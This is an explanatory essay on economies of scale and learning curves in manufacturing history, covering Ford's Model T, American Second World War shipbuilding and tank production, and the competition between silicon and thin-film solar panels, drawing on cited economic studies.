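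The Model T mostly sold to people who would otherwise have had no car, and whose main alternative was probably a horse. Between 1908 and 1915, the number of cars per person grew by 840 percent in the least rural quarter of American states and by 2,050 percent in the most rural quarter. In 1923, Fords made up more than 90 percent of the cars in 17 counties, but less than 20 percent in Manhattan.

### Steam and electric cars

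In 1900, petrol cars made up about a fifth of American output, and steam and electric cars shared the rest. The economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen studied more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942 to find out why electric cars lost, and summarised the results in the Scientific American article *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. They found that electric cars were more expensive than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance. In the 1910s, electric cars could travel about 90 miles on a charge.

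Taalbi and Nielsen blame the lack of electricity for the electric car's failure. Manufacturers chose between petrol and batteries in the first years of the century, when only cities had much electricity, and they stayed with petrol as the grid spread. Private utilities made little money from households, and in the early 1930s most homes still had a poor supply or none. The researchers simulated the grid developing 15 or 20 years earlier, and found that this would have been enough to shift the advantage to electric cars, especially in large cities. LSE's *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021) gives the study's estimate that electric cars might have reached 68 to 79 percent of the market if the grid had developed 20 years earlier.

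This kind of simulation assumes that manufacturers would have kept responding to electricity supply as they did in the real data, even in a very different market. Taalbi and Nielsen themselves think the most likely outcome would have been a divided market, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. The explanation also doesn't cover steam cars, which needed no grid but had other drawbacks, such as the wait for the boiler to heat up.

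Ford's volume did not decide the contest between petrol and electric cars. According to Taalbi and Nielsen, the industry was already committed to petrol by the 1910s, and Ford's moving assembly line dates from 1913. Mass production helped lock in that choice, because an electric car now had to compete with a petrol car costing a few hundred dollars. But petrol's early lead came from the lack of an electricity grid. A farmer without electricity would have had no use for even a better and cheaper electric car.

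### General Motors overtakes Ford

According to *The End of Model T* (2008), Ford sold 1.7 million cars in 1923, while General Motors sold 800,000, including 465,000 Chevrolets, the company's cheapest brand. Four years later Ford had fallen behind Chevrolet.

Americans had grown richer, and many now wanted more than basic transport. Chevrolets had three forward gears where the Model T had two, according to conceptcarz's *Ford Model T*. General Motors also tried to attract families with two-tone paint and a nickel-plated radiator, as described in The Henry Ford's *Chevrolet Advertisement, "Finest Quality Sedan at Low Cost," 1925*. Buyers increasingly wanted closed cars, with a roof and windows, and these rose from 27 percent of Model T output in 1923 to 41 percent in 1926. But Ford's price advantage was most striking in its open cars. In 1925 its four-door sedan cost $660, about two and a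 half times as much as its cheapest open model.

Ford also had to compete with its own old cars. Model Ts lasted so well that buyers who wanted the cheapest possible transport could get a used one for very little money. Production experience was also no longer lowering Ford's costs quickly. The total number of Model Ts built had once doubled in less than a year, but the last doubling, which cut costs by about 14 percent, took about four years.

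In "Limits of the Learning Curve", a 1974 article in the Harvard Business Review, William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne used Ford as a warning to other manufacturers. They argued that the steps Ford took to cut the cost of the Model T also made the company unable to change the car. The article questioned the learning curve, which Frank Andress had presented as a production tool in 1954, according to AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve*.

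Henry Ford's description of his factory, published five years before Model T production ended, suggests why the car was hard to change. A set of machines built for one casting is scrap once the casting changes. Workers who know one operation have little to contribute to a new design. Ford also refused any improvement that would make earlier Model Ts obsolete, so that the owner of a ten-year-old car could fit new parts. That promise was good for customers, but it ruled out most large changes.

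The factory had some flexibility, though. Ford replaced gas headlights with electric ones in 1915 and offered an electric starter from 1919. *1926 Ford Model T* records that the company introduced mostly steel bodies, a choice of colours and larger rear brakes for that year's model. General Motors also made cars by the hundred thousand but changed them more often, so the rigidity seems to have come more from Henry Ford's decision to build everything around one permanent product than from volume itself. In 1931, *Moving Forward*, by Ford and Crowther, devoted a chapter to "flexible mass production".

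Ford's output fell by 19 percent in 1926. *Henry Ford and the Model T* (Gross, 2012) describes Henry Ford and his son Edsel driving the fifteen-millionth Model T out of the factory on 26 May 1927. The company then stopped making cars for nearly six months while it prepared a replacement, the Model A. At the 1926 rate, it would have made almost 780,000 cars in six months.

Eli and colleagues cite research by Daniel Raff, who concluded that Chevrolet did not roughly match Ford's unit costs until 1926 or 1927. Ford was therefore still the cheaper producer when its sales began to slip, so cost does not explain why buyers left. Ford had won the market with low costs when most buyers were choosing between a Model T and no car, but low costs mattered less once those buyers were choosing their second car.

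### How Ford's methods spread

Chevrolet took about 13 years from the first moving line to match Ford's costs, though Ford had been open about its methods. Ford let two journalists, Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote, study the factory in detail and publish its production figures in a 1915 book. The museum's curator suggests Henry Ford was confident that nobody would catch up soon. When Chevrolet did catch up, it had made far fewer cars in total than Ford, so it had evidently gained some of Ford's experience through publications and people. William Knudsen, who had run much of Ford's production, joined Chevrolet in 1922.

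The methods spread more slowly abroad. Citroën introduced assembly lines in France in 1919 and Opel in Germany in 1924, six and eleven years after Highland Park. Ford's own factory in Manchester at first only assembled parts from America. In 1924 Ford made about 1.8 million vehicles in the United States and exported 143,000 of them. It made another 72,000 in Canada.

Price was a large part of the difficulty of selling the Model T abroad. Eli and colleagues collected newspaper advertisements from 18 countries in 1914 and 13 in 1922, and found that the car cost roughly 20 to 130 percent more abroad than in the United States. Tariffs and the expense of producing outside Detroit contributed to the difference. Henry Ford also refused to adapt the car to other markets.

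Britain had 36 percent as many motor vehicles per person as the United States in 1913, and only 14 percent as many in 1929. Over the same years it rose from 17 to 25 percent of the American level in telephones. The First World War held back European car makers, but neutral Switzerland also fell behind in cars. Canada stayed at about half the American level, even though car ownership there grew quickly during the war.

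High prices kept these markets too small to make full use of Ford's kind of machinery. In 1924 Ford's English factory made 27,497 vehicles, about as many as the three chassis lines at Highland Park could assemble in 23 working days in 1914.

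## American and German arms production in the Second World War

In 1927 Ford stopped making cars for nearly six months to change models. From 1940 the American government asked Ford and thousands of other manufacturers to make a much bigger change, from cars and household goods to bombers, tanks and ships. People often cite their success as proof that quantity beats quality, saying that America made plain weapons in huge numbers while Germany made better ones in small numbers and lost. Liberty ships, a type of American cargo ship, fit this account fairly well, but the Sherman tank fits it less well, partly because Germany mass-produced tanks too.

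### Liberty ships

In January 1941 the United States announced that it would supply 200 cargo ships to Britain, which was losing merchant ships to German submarines. The Maritime Commission, the federal agency in charge, chose a simple design based on a British freighter, with an old type of piston steam engine and a speed of about 11 knots. Steam turbines would have made the ships faster, but they needed large precision gears, and the few factories that could cut such gears were busy making them for warships.

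American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, calls this by far the largest production run of a single ship design. In 1943 the yards delivered an average of 3.4 a day, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*.

Shipbuilders traditionally build a hull piece by piece on the ways, the berths from which they launch it. A yard's output therefore depends on how many ways it has and how long each ship occupies one. A yard with 12 ways can launch 73 ships a year if each spends 60 days there, and 146 if each spends 30.

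The yards that built Liberty ships moved as much work as possible off the slipways. Steel plates entered the yard on the inland side and passed through a large prefabrication area, where workers welded them into sections of the ship. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the hull. In the prefabrication area, workers could hold the plates at an angle that made welding easier or let them use automatic welding machines. This saved a great deal of time, because each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints and welders did about a third of the direct labour. After the launch, the ship moved to a nearby dock for painting and wiring, and the yard usually laid the next keel on the empty slipway within a day.

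The table gives Thompson's figures for the four largest yards. It leaves out a ship that the Richmond yard built in seven days as a publicity stunt.

| Yard | Liberty ships built | Labour hours per ship, in thousands (first / last / record) | Days to build (first / last / record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 336 | 1,735 / 475 / 406 | 273 / 48 / 31 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 351 | 1,164 / 352 / 302 | 159 / 27 / 25 |
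| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 284 | 1,199 / 465 / 412 | 244 / 40 / 28 |
| Oregon, Portland | 330 | 1,058 / 530 / 294 | 253 / 25 / 20 |

Costs at the Calship yard fell much less than labour did, because the yard still had to pay for each ship's steel and engine. Its last Liberty ship took 73 percent fewer hours to build than its first, but the cost fell by only 29 percent, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million. Over 336 ships, labour fell by about 14 percent and cost by about 4 percent with each doubling of output.

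The Liberty ship comes close to a real victory for scale over design. Faster cargo ships existed and were harder for submarines to catch, but the Maritime Commission preferred a slow ship that it could get immediately and in great numbers. A shortage of gears contributed to that choice, so low cost was not the only reason for it. The preference was also temporary. In April 1943 the Commission approved $4.7 million to convert the Calship yard to the Victory ship, which was faster but heavier and more complex. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* notes that the Commission intended the Liberties to last five years, but many were still sailing in the 1960s.

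### Learning, equipment and cracked hulls

Economists long treated the Liberty yards as some of the best evidence that workers and managers learn by doing. An early study found that labour per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent each time a yard's total output doubled. But researchers had assumed that a yard's equipment, technology and ship quality stayed much the same. Thompson went through the Maritime Commission's records in the National Archives and concluded that all three assumptions were wrong.

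The yards kept adding equipment. The Commission eventually approved about three times as much money for Calship as it had for the yard's ways and original facilities. The later sums paid for a bigger prefabrication plant, more welding machines, and cranes that could lift larger sections. Because equipment and total output grew together, a study that leaves out equipment attributes the gains from both to experience. Calship also built its early ships by slower methods, because much of the yard was still under construction when it laid its first keel. Thompson estimates that the low productivity of the first dozen or so ships could explain perhaps half of the later improvement.

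As shipyards built Liberty ships faster, quality fell, and more than a tenth of the fleet developed fractures, a few of them disastrous. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can spread into the next one. Thompson blames bad welding caused by poor supervision and bonuses for fast work, and finds that ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. Naval Gazing places more blame on design flaws, which small changes essentially fixed.

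In his 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that learning explained almost none of the yards' productivity gains after accounting for other factors. In the published version (Thompson 2001), he made the weaker claim that estimates of learning depend heavily on whether they account for equipment, and that the yards gained part of their productivity at the expense of quality.

Thompson argues that Calship's major investments followed directly from increases in the government's orders, rather than from what managers learned by building ships. Its first contract was for 31 ships, and a year later it won another for 109 more. If he is right, volume still made the ships cheaper to build, but mainly by justifying more equipment, so a rival with the same orders and enough money could have caught up quickly.

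### War orders as a natural experiment

The Liberty records cover one product. For *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer collected data on hundreds, and used them to separate experience from general technical progress. They assumed that the unit cost c depends on both:

$$c = c_0\, Z^{-b}\, e^{-at}$$

Here Z is cumulative output, as in Wright's law, and b is the effect of experience. The exponent a is the rate at which cost falls each month however much the factory makes. Wartime orders depended on the fighting rather than on price. An official review board noted in 1943 that for a war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders surged and later collapsed, so experience grew quickly in some months and slowly in others. If costs fell faster in the months when experience grew faster, the difference measures b, and the fall that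 would have happened without any new experience measures a.

The researchers used three sets of data. The first gives monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, 124 of them for aircraft and the rest for ships and vehicles. The second gives the unit costs of 523 military products at an early and a late date. Some of this data comes from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third is an index of contract prices for branches of the War Department. The table converts their main estimates into percentages.

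| Data | Fall per doubling of output, ignoring the time trend | Fall per doubling, allowing for the time trend | Fall per year without new experience | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours (152 series) | 16% | 14% | 23% | 33% |
| Unit costs (523 products) | 7% | 4% | 5% | 60% |
| Contract prices (7 branches) | 12% | 7% | 5% | 54% |

Labour hours fell much faster than costs. One reason may be that aircraft, which dominate the first dataset, improved faster than most products. Another may be that new machines saved labour but cost money themselves.

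The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend. The results also depend on how much of each product the country had made before the war. The researchers had to estimate this, but they think the passage of time could account for at most about 70 percent of the fall under plausible assumptions. They did not measure equipment or research for each product, so "experience" here includes anything that grew with total output, such as Calship's cranes.

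Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that the rate of output made almost no difference once they allowed for experience and time. For example, Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. By contrast, Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing once the company cut back production of the B-17 bomber. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that this pattern does not hold across their data.

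### Aircraft plants at full stretch

Even in wartime, the government preferred to order from plants that it expected to deliver. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) finds that the aircraft production lines that gained the most experience had already been more productive over the previous year. A simple estimate of the learning curve would therefore wrongly attribute the lines' earlier advantage to experience.

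Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using shifts in military strategy. The armed forces needed trainers early in the war and transport planes later, and bombers turned out to need fighter escorts. These shifts did not depend on how well a particular factory was doing. For each production line (one model at one plant), he predicted orders from the number of aircraft of the same broad type that all the other lines made that month. The data cover 61 plants and 83 models.

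When predicted orders rose by 1 percent, output per hour of labour rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was 60 to 100 percent larger at plants that had been working closest to their limits early in the war. A plant already working long shifts can't meet a new order just by running its machines for longer, so it has to find a better method. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". Busy plants passed about 10 percent of their production hours to subcontractors within six months of a rise in orders, and they kept absenteeism down better than other plants. He also found signs that busy plants with many orders were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with assembly lines and standard parts.

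After January 1942 the aircraft industry's labour hours and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft it made grew about 3.5-fold. The number of aircraft made per labour hour and per unit of floor space therefore rose by around 40 percent. The aircraft also got bigger, so productivity measured by weight rose more, by roughly 250 percent.

Ilzetzki cannot say whether the plants improved because of their experience or their current rate of output, since the two moved together in his data. But his result shows that orders caused at least part of the improvement.

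### How long conversion took

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country could not make that many. Orders rose during the next year and a half but increased sharply only after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In 1944 alone, American plants made about twice Roosevelt's target.

Calship, a new yard, delivered its first ship more than 13 months after construction of the yard began. Work started on 10 January 1941, the yard laid its first keel in May, and it delivered the ship on 27 February 1942. It set its record for building speed in June 1943, 16 months after that first delivery. Ford's M-20, a simpler product made in an existing factory, took much less time, going from first production to peak output in about four months.

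Machinery was scarce early on. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which coordinated industry, replaced its 12 criteria for awarding contracts with three. The first was fast delivery, another favoured firms that needed the least new equipment, and price was dropped. Materials also ran short. In July 1942 the Maritime Commission cancelled a contract for 200 Liberty ships at a new yard in New Orleans, citing a shortage of steel.

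Labour was scarce when America entered the war because the economy was close to full employment. Workers at the typical aircraft plant averaged nearly 50 hours a week in 1942. By the end of that year, the typical plant was using 52 percent of its round-the-clock capacity, up from a more usual 35 percent. Hours and capacity use both fell in 1943 while output surged, which suggests that better methods had begun to replace long hours.

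Design changes also interrupted mass production. Ford blamed them for delays at Willow Run, its huge bomber plant near Detroit. To limit the disruption, the Army let factories make a standard aircraft and send it to a separate centre that added weapons and other special equipment. Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 when it had made only 134 of the 6,981 it would eventually build in Seattle.

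These delays may help explain why productivity fell in American manufacturing as a whole. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945, or about 19 percent in total. Productivity can rise quickly in every bomber plant and still fall overall, because a worker who moves from a car factory to a bomber plant leaves a product the firm knows how to make for one it is just starting to learn.

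### The Sherman, the Panther and the Tiger

The Sherman was the main American tank. Factories built 49,234 of them between February 1942 and July 1945. The German figures in the table come from Panzerworld's *Armor Production Numbers* and leave out vehicles that used the same chassis for other purposes.

| Tank | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | Total | Approximate weight (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
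| Sherman | – | – | – | – | 49,234 | 32 |
| Panther | 0 | 1,771 | 3,777 | 439 | 5,987 | 45 |
| Tiger I | 79 | 647 | 623 | 0 | 1,349 | 57 |

America therefore built 6.7 Shermans for every Panther or Tiger I. Because the German tanks were heavier, the ratio by weight was only about 4.5 to 1. The Sherman did not have such an advantage on any battlefield, because America sent many Shermans to the Pacific and to its allies, and Germany also built thousands of smaller tanks and turretless assault guns.

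Germany tried to mass-produce tanks. Panther output more than doubled between 1943 and 1944, and Panzerworld credits the reforms of Albert Speer, the armaments minister, for the growth in German production. Without weapons and radios, a Panther cost about 117,000 reichsmarks, only modestly more than the older Panzer IV at 103,000 and less than half as much as a Tiger at 250,000. Converting these prices into dollars would be a poor way to judge efficiency, because the state controlled prices and German industry relied heavily on forced labour.

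The Panther was better than the Sherman in a direct fight. American firing tests in Normandy in the summer of 1944 found that the Sherman's original 75 mm gun and its newer 76 mm gun both did badly against German armour. According to World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch*, nobody cared much by the time the full results were ready in late August, because Shermans were advancing rapidly across France. Concern about the guns returned that winter, when the advance stopped and the Germans attacked in the Ardennes.

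In March 1945 General Eisenhower, the Allied commander, told two of his division commanders that soldiers knew the Sherman could not survive "a ding-dong, head-on fight with a Panther", according to Weapons and Warfare's *American Armored Doctrine And Equipment I*. But he thought they also valued the Sherman's reliability and mobility, and understood that a tank had to be easy to ship overseas. He was responding to newspaper stories that the Sherman was inferior, so he had a reason to defend it.

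The Panther was very unreliable, particularly at first. About 200 of them went into action at Kursk in July 1943, and within a week most had broken down or been damaged. A broken-down tank reduces an army's strength just as a missing one does. If two armies have 1,000 tanks each, but 90 percent of one army's tanks are working and only 60 percent of the other's, the first can send 900 into battle and the second only 600. The University of Illinois Archives' *A Poor Defense* describes how easily Shermans caught fire, but also credits their divisions with very efficient repair crews.

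The combat record also gives no simple ratio of Shermans to Panthers. In 1954 the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories studied some of the engagements fought by two American armoured divisions, recording losses, ranges and the defender's advantage. According to the report, reproduced in World War 2 in Review, so small a sample calls for caution. Crews and circumstances also mattered. At Arracourt in Lorraine, in September 1944, experienced Sherman crews defeated German units that had many new Panthers but poorly trained men.

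The Sherman's success was also not clearly a victory for scale over design, because the American army could not have chosen the German Panther instead. Its alternative was the M26, a heavier American tank that reached Europe only in early 1945. By keeping the Sherman in production, the army got more tanks sooner and could keep them supplied with familiar spare parts. Scale was one reason for that choice, but even if the M26 had cost the same, the army would have had good reasons to hesitate, because a heavier tank was harder to ship and many bridges could not carry it.

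### Resources and bombing

Many historians think that production methods mattered less than resources. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), Adam Tooze emphasises that Germany had much less oil, steel and labour than the countries it was fighting. The United States alone made more than twice as much steel as Germany, so it could have built more weapons even if its factories had been no more efficient.

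In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips O'Brien argues that Allied air and sea power decided the war largely by destroying German and Japanese equipment before it reached the battlefield, or by preventing its production. German bombers could not reach American factories, so American firms could concentrate production in a few enormous plants. German firms had to disperse theirs and lost some of the savings of large-scale production.

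Direct attacks on tank factories had mixed results. Raids on the Henschel works at Kassel, which made the Tiger, put 95 percent of the floor space out of use within 15 days and cut output by 70 percent over three months, a loss of about two months' production. But over a similar period the MAN works, which made Panthers, lost only 35 percent of its output, and Krupp lost 15 percent. Panther output still reached its peak in 1944.

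Attacks on fuel did more damage. In May 1944 Allied bombers began a campaign against the plants that made synthetic oil from coal. Germany built more Panthers that year than in any other, but it was running out of fuel to train their crews and drive the tanks into battle.

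## Silicon solar panels against thin film

Governments created most of the demand for solar panels by subsidising the people who installed them. Those buyers compared prices, unlike the American government in the Second World War, which cared more about when a ship or tank would arrive than about what it cost. Around 2008 many investors expected solar buyers to switch from crystalline silicon, the established design, to thin film, a newer one that needs far less material. Thin film's market share had reached nearly 20 percent by 2009, according to Recharge's *How thin-film can seize the opportunity to stage a comeback*, but it was about 2 percent in 2025.

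### Wafers and coatings

In both designs, sunlight frees electrons in a semiconductor, and the electrons flow as a current. To make a crystalline silicon panel, a manufacturer purifies silicon into polysilicon, melts it, lets it solidify into a large ingot and saws the ingot into thin slices called wafers. Each wafer becomes a solar cell, and the manufacturer wires dozens of cells together behind a sheet of glass. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, give 180 micrometres as the typical thickness of a wafer in 2012, and estimate that sawing wasted about half the silicon.

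A thin-film manufacturer coats glass directly with a semiconductor that absorbs light so strongly that a layer a few micrometres thick is enough. The usual coatings are amorphous (non-crystalline) silicon, cadmium telluride, and CIGS, a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. This method needs no polysilicon, ingots, saws or separate cells. Markus Beck, a former chief technologist of the thin-film company First Solar, claimed in pv magazine USA that thin film can be 2.5 to 3 times as capital-efficient as silicon, counting every stage from polysilicon to finished panel.

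The main weakness of thin film was its efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. Hamberg (2011), in *Falling silicon prices shakes up solar manufacturing industry*, gives 10 to 12 percent for thin film and 14 to 16 percent for crystalline silicon. A less efficient panel must be larger to produce the same power, so it needs more land, racks and installation labour.

### The silicon shortage

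Until the mid-2000s, solar companies mostly used silicon that chipmakers had rejected. Then Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, and its solar capacity grew more than 38-fold between 2000 and 2006. By 2007 the solar industry was using more polysilicon than the chip industry, and producers could not keep up. Hamberg reports that the price rose from $30 a kilogram in 2001 to $450 in early 2008.

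The industry quotes panel prices per watt of output in full sun. Kavlak and colleagues' figures imply that a typical panel in 2012 took about 5.4 grams of polysilicon per watt, including waste. At $450 a kilogram, that silicon would have cost about $2.40 per watt, more than twice what the whole panel cost in 2012. Panels in 2008 probably needed even more silicon per watt, though some manufacturers had fixed-price contracts.

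Thin film avoided this expense and attracted heavy investment. At least five American thin-film start-ups each raised $100 million or more in 2007 and 2008, according to *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (Hart, 2020), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. As late as 2010, some analysts expected thin film to take 30 percent of the market by 2013.

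The high price of polysilicon ended the shortage by making new plants very profitable. Many opened just as the financial crisis was slowing the growth in demand for panels, and by 2011 polysilicon was selling for as little as $50 a kilogram. The crisis also hurt thin film because banks became more cautious about lending to solar projects and preferred panels with a long record of working.

### Solyndra

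Solyndra, a Californian start-up, sealed a CIGS film inside glass tubes instead of coating flat sheets. The tubes could catch light reflected from the roof. Wind blew between them, so installers did not need heavy racks. One German installer committed to buying $615 million worth of them, and the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan for a new factory.

Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011. Scientific American's *How Solyndra's Failure Promises a Brighter Future for Solar Power* reported that its panels cost more than $3 a watt when silicon panels cost about $1.20, and concluded that the company had solved a problem that no longer existed. If polysilicon had stayed at $450 a kilogram instead of falling to $50, silicon panels would have cost roughly $3.35 a watt, and Solyndra might have competed with them. But First Solar was making flat thin-film panels for 73 cents a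 watt, less than a quarter of Solyndra's cost. Solyndra's tubular panels were hard to make and ship, and the company would have struggled against First Solar even if silicon had stayed expensive.

Thin film in general was still cheaper per watt than silicon that month, at an average of 92 cents against $1.18, according to Hamberg. But it needed more area to produce the same power, which added to the cost of installation. In full sun, a square metre of silicon panel at 15 percent efficiency produces 150 watts, while thin film at 11 percent produces 110. On those figures, silicon was cheaper overall if land, racks and labour cost more than about $106 per square metre of panel, so thin film made most sense where land and labour were cheap.

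### Why silicon panels became cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues worked out why the cost of silicon panels fell between 1980 and 2012. They used manufacturing costs rather than prices, because prices also depend on competition between companies. The table gives their figures in 2015 dollars per watt. Plant-dependent costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment depreciation, which are lower per panel in a larger factory.

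| Part of the cost | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 10.88 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Other materials | 9.17 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| Plant-dependent costs | 9.01 | 2.33 | 0.38 |
| Total | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |

The researchers wrote the cost per watt, C, as a formula:

$$C = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma A \eta y}\left[A v \rho p_s + cA + p_0\left(\frac{K}{K_0}\right)^{-b}\right]$$

The three terms in the brackets are the costs of silicon, other materials and running the plant, for one wafer of area A. In the first term, v is the thickness of silicon used, including waste, ρ is its density and p_s its price. In the second, c is the cost of other materials per unit of area. In the third, K is the number of panels the plant makes in a year, and p₀ is the running cost per wafer in a plant of standard size K₀. The fraction in front converts the total into a cost per watt, using the panel's efficiency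 η, the yield y, the strength of sunlight σ and the share of the panel that the cells cover, α.

The exponent b sets the economies of scale. At the researchers' value of 0.27, doubling a plant's output cuts its plant-dependent cost per panel by 17 percent. Between 2001 and 2012 the typical plant's output grew about 41-fold, from 80,900 panels a year to 3.35 million. Since 41^(−0.27) is about 0.37, that growth alone would cut plant-dependent cost per panel by about 63 percent.

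Efficiency, yield and wafer size changed at the same time, and their effects multiply. To estimate how much each factor saved, the researchers multiplied the average of each part of the cost over the period by the change in the logarithm of each factor. Plant-dependent cost averaged about $1.08 a watt, and the logarithm of the scale factor fell by about 1.0. Larger plants therefore saved $1.08 out of a total fall of $3.00, or 36 percent.

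| What changed | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

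Kavlak and colleagues sorted these changes by cause. They attributed better efficiency, larger wafers and lower silicon use to research, and higher yield to learning in the factory. They split the savings on other materials equally between research and economies of scale. Over the whole period, research accounted for 59 percent of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22 percent and learning for 7 percent.

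Those totals mostly reflect the years before 2001, when 89 percent of the dollar fall in cost occurred. The percentage falls in the two periods were closer, at 86 and 74 percent. Weighting the periods by their logarithmic falls raises scale's share to about 30 percent and leaves research with a little over half. For 2001 to 2012 alone, scale accounts for 47 percent and research for 43 percent under the same sorting. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* describes scale as the largest cause in the later period, while the paper describes it as approaching research in importance. The four-point gap is too small to matter because much of the sorting depended on judgement.

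The exponent is also uncertain. It comes from a 1997 comparison of plants of two sizes, long before anyone built plants as large as those of 2012. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet used 0.18. With that value, a 41-fold increase in output cuts plant-dependent cost by 49 percent rather than 63 percent, and larger plants explain 24 percent of the fall after 2001 rather than 36 percent.

Scale and research were also linked, because companies paid for much of their research in the expectation of a growing market. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market caused about 60 percent of the fall in cost, counting the effects of economies of scale, learning and half of all research. The efficiency of silicon panels nearly doubled, from 8 percent in 1980 to 15.2 percent in 2012, partly because large sales made the panels worth improving.

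### How China took the lead

Most of the new factories were in China. Hart reports that the country's share of world cell production rose from 14 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2013, almost all of it crystalline silicon. Many founders of the leading companies had trained in Australia or elsewhere in the West. They raised money from American investors and bought complete production lines from Germany.

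Chinese manufacturers also had help from local governments, which offered cheap land, electricity and credit. State-owned banks in Wuxi lent one manufacturer, Suntech, $3.7 billion at low interest between 2005 and 2012. Such credit let companies keep producing at a loss. The median operating margin of a group of large, mostly Chinese manufacturers was about minus 40 percent in 2011.

An industry analyst told Recharge that silicon manufacturers had lost as much as $5 billion on sales of $30 billion that year, and that prices were about 15 percent below a sustainable level. If so, a sustainable price for silicon panels in September 2011 would have been about $1.38 a watt. Thin film would then have been 46 cents a watt cheaper than silicon instead of 26, which could have led many buyers to choose it.

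Manufacturing costs fell by 74 percent between 2001 and 2012, which selling below cost can't explain. Researchers at MIT and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory found that a Chinese panel was about 20 percent cheaper than an American one in 2012. They attributed a sixth of the gap to subsidies and the rest to larger factories and a better network of suppliers. By 2018 the gap had grown to 32 percent, measured by the lowest price at which a manufacturer could stay in business.

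Hart objects that the distinction between subsidy and scale is meaningless, because Chinese companies could not have built such large factories without state credit and a protected home market. He is right that the two are hard to separate. Evergreen Solar, an American maker of silicon panels, closed its Massachusetts plant in 2011 and moved production to Wuhan, where it and its local government partners borrowed two-thirds of the factory's cost from state banks. Subsidy probably explains much of why the factories were in China and why they survived the losses of 2011 and 2012, but once the factories existed, they did make panels more cheaply.

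Western silicon companies suffered along with thin-film ones. Of 238 companies that had started making solar panels since 1978, 104 had left the industry by 2015. Thin-film start-ups did worse, with 27 of 34 gone.

### How First Solar survived

First Solar, which makes cadmium telluride panels, dates from 1990, well before the boom. In 2011 its panels cost 73 cents a watt to make, so it could profit at prices that ruined its rivals. It had also learned to reproduce its manufacturing process in new plants, which other thin-film companies never managed. Beck blames their failures on poor manufacturing and impatient investors.

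The company also created demand for its panels by building solar farms with them. Federal loan guarantees supported three of these projects, which used more than a gigawatt (a billion watts) of panels between late 2011 and early 2015. By 2014 more than two-thirds of the company's revenue came from developing projects.

First Solar now depends heavily on American policy. It booked new American orders at 36 cents a watt in mid-2026, according to TaiyangNews' *First Solar Keeps 2026 Guidance With 45.1 GW Backlog* (2026). The world price of silicon panels was about 9 cents a watt at the end of 2025. Tariffs and restrictions on Chinese-linked suppliers protect First Solar from most of these cheaper panels, and developers who use American-made panels can qualify for an extra tax credit.

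The company also receives tax credits for making panels in the United States. In its October results, First Solar (2026) forecast a gross profit of $2.4 to $2.6 billion for the year, including about $2.1 billion in these credits. It expected to sell 16 to 17 gigawatts, so the credits come to about 13 cents a watt, more than the world price of a silicon panel. First Solar's success in 2011 showed that thin film could compete on cost at the time, but its 2026 profits are not evidence that it still can.

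### Did the surge harm innovation?

Hart argues that China's expansion locked in silicon instead of a thin-film design that might have become better. His strongest evidence is that in 2006 cadmium telluride panels cost about half as much per watt as silicon panels, even though cumulative production of silicon panels was nearly 200 times larger. Under Wright's law, a design produced in such small quantities should have been far more expensive. The silicon shortage exaggerated thin film's cost advantage, but thin film was clearly a serious rival.

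Hart then modelled a case in which a second company made as many cadmium telluride panels as First Solar did from 2007 onwards. With a learning rate of 20 percent for both designs, thin film ends up about 80 percent cheaper than silicon. The extra company cannot explain that gap, because doubling thin film's output at that learning rate would lower its cost by no more than 20 percent, and in Hart's own data the real costs of the two designs were equal by 2014.

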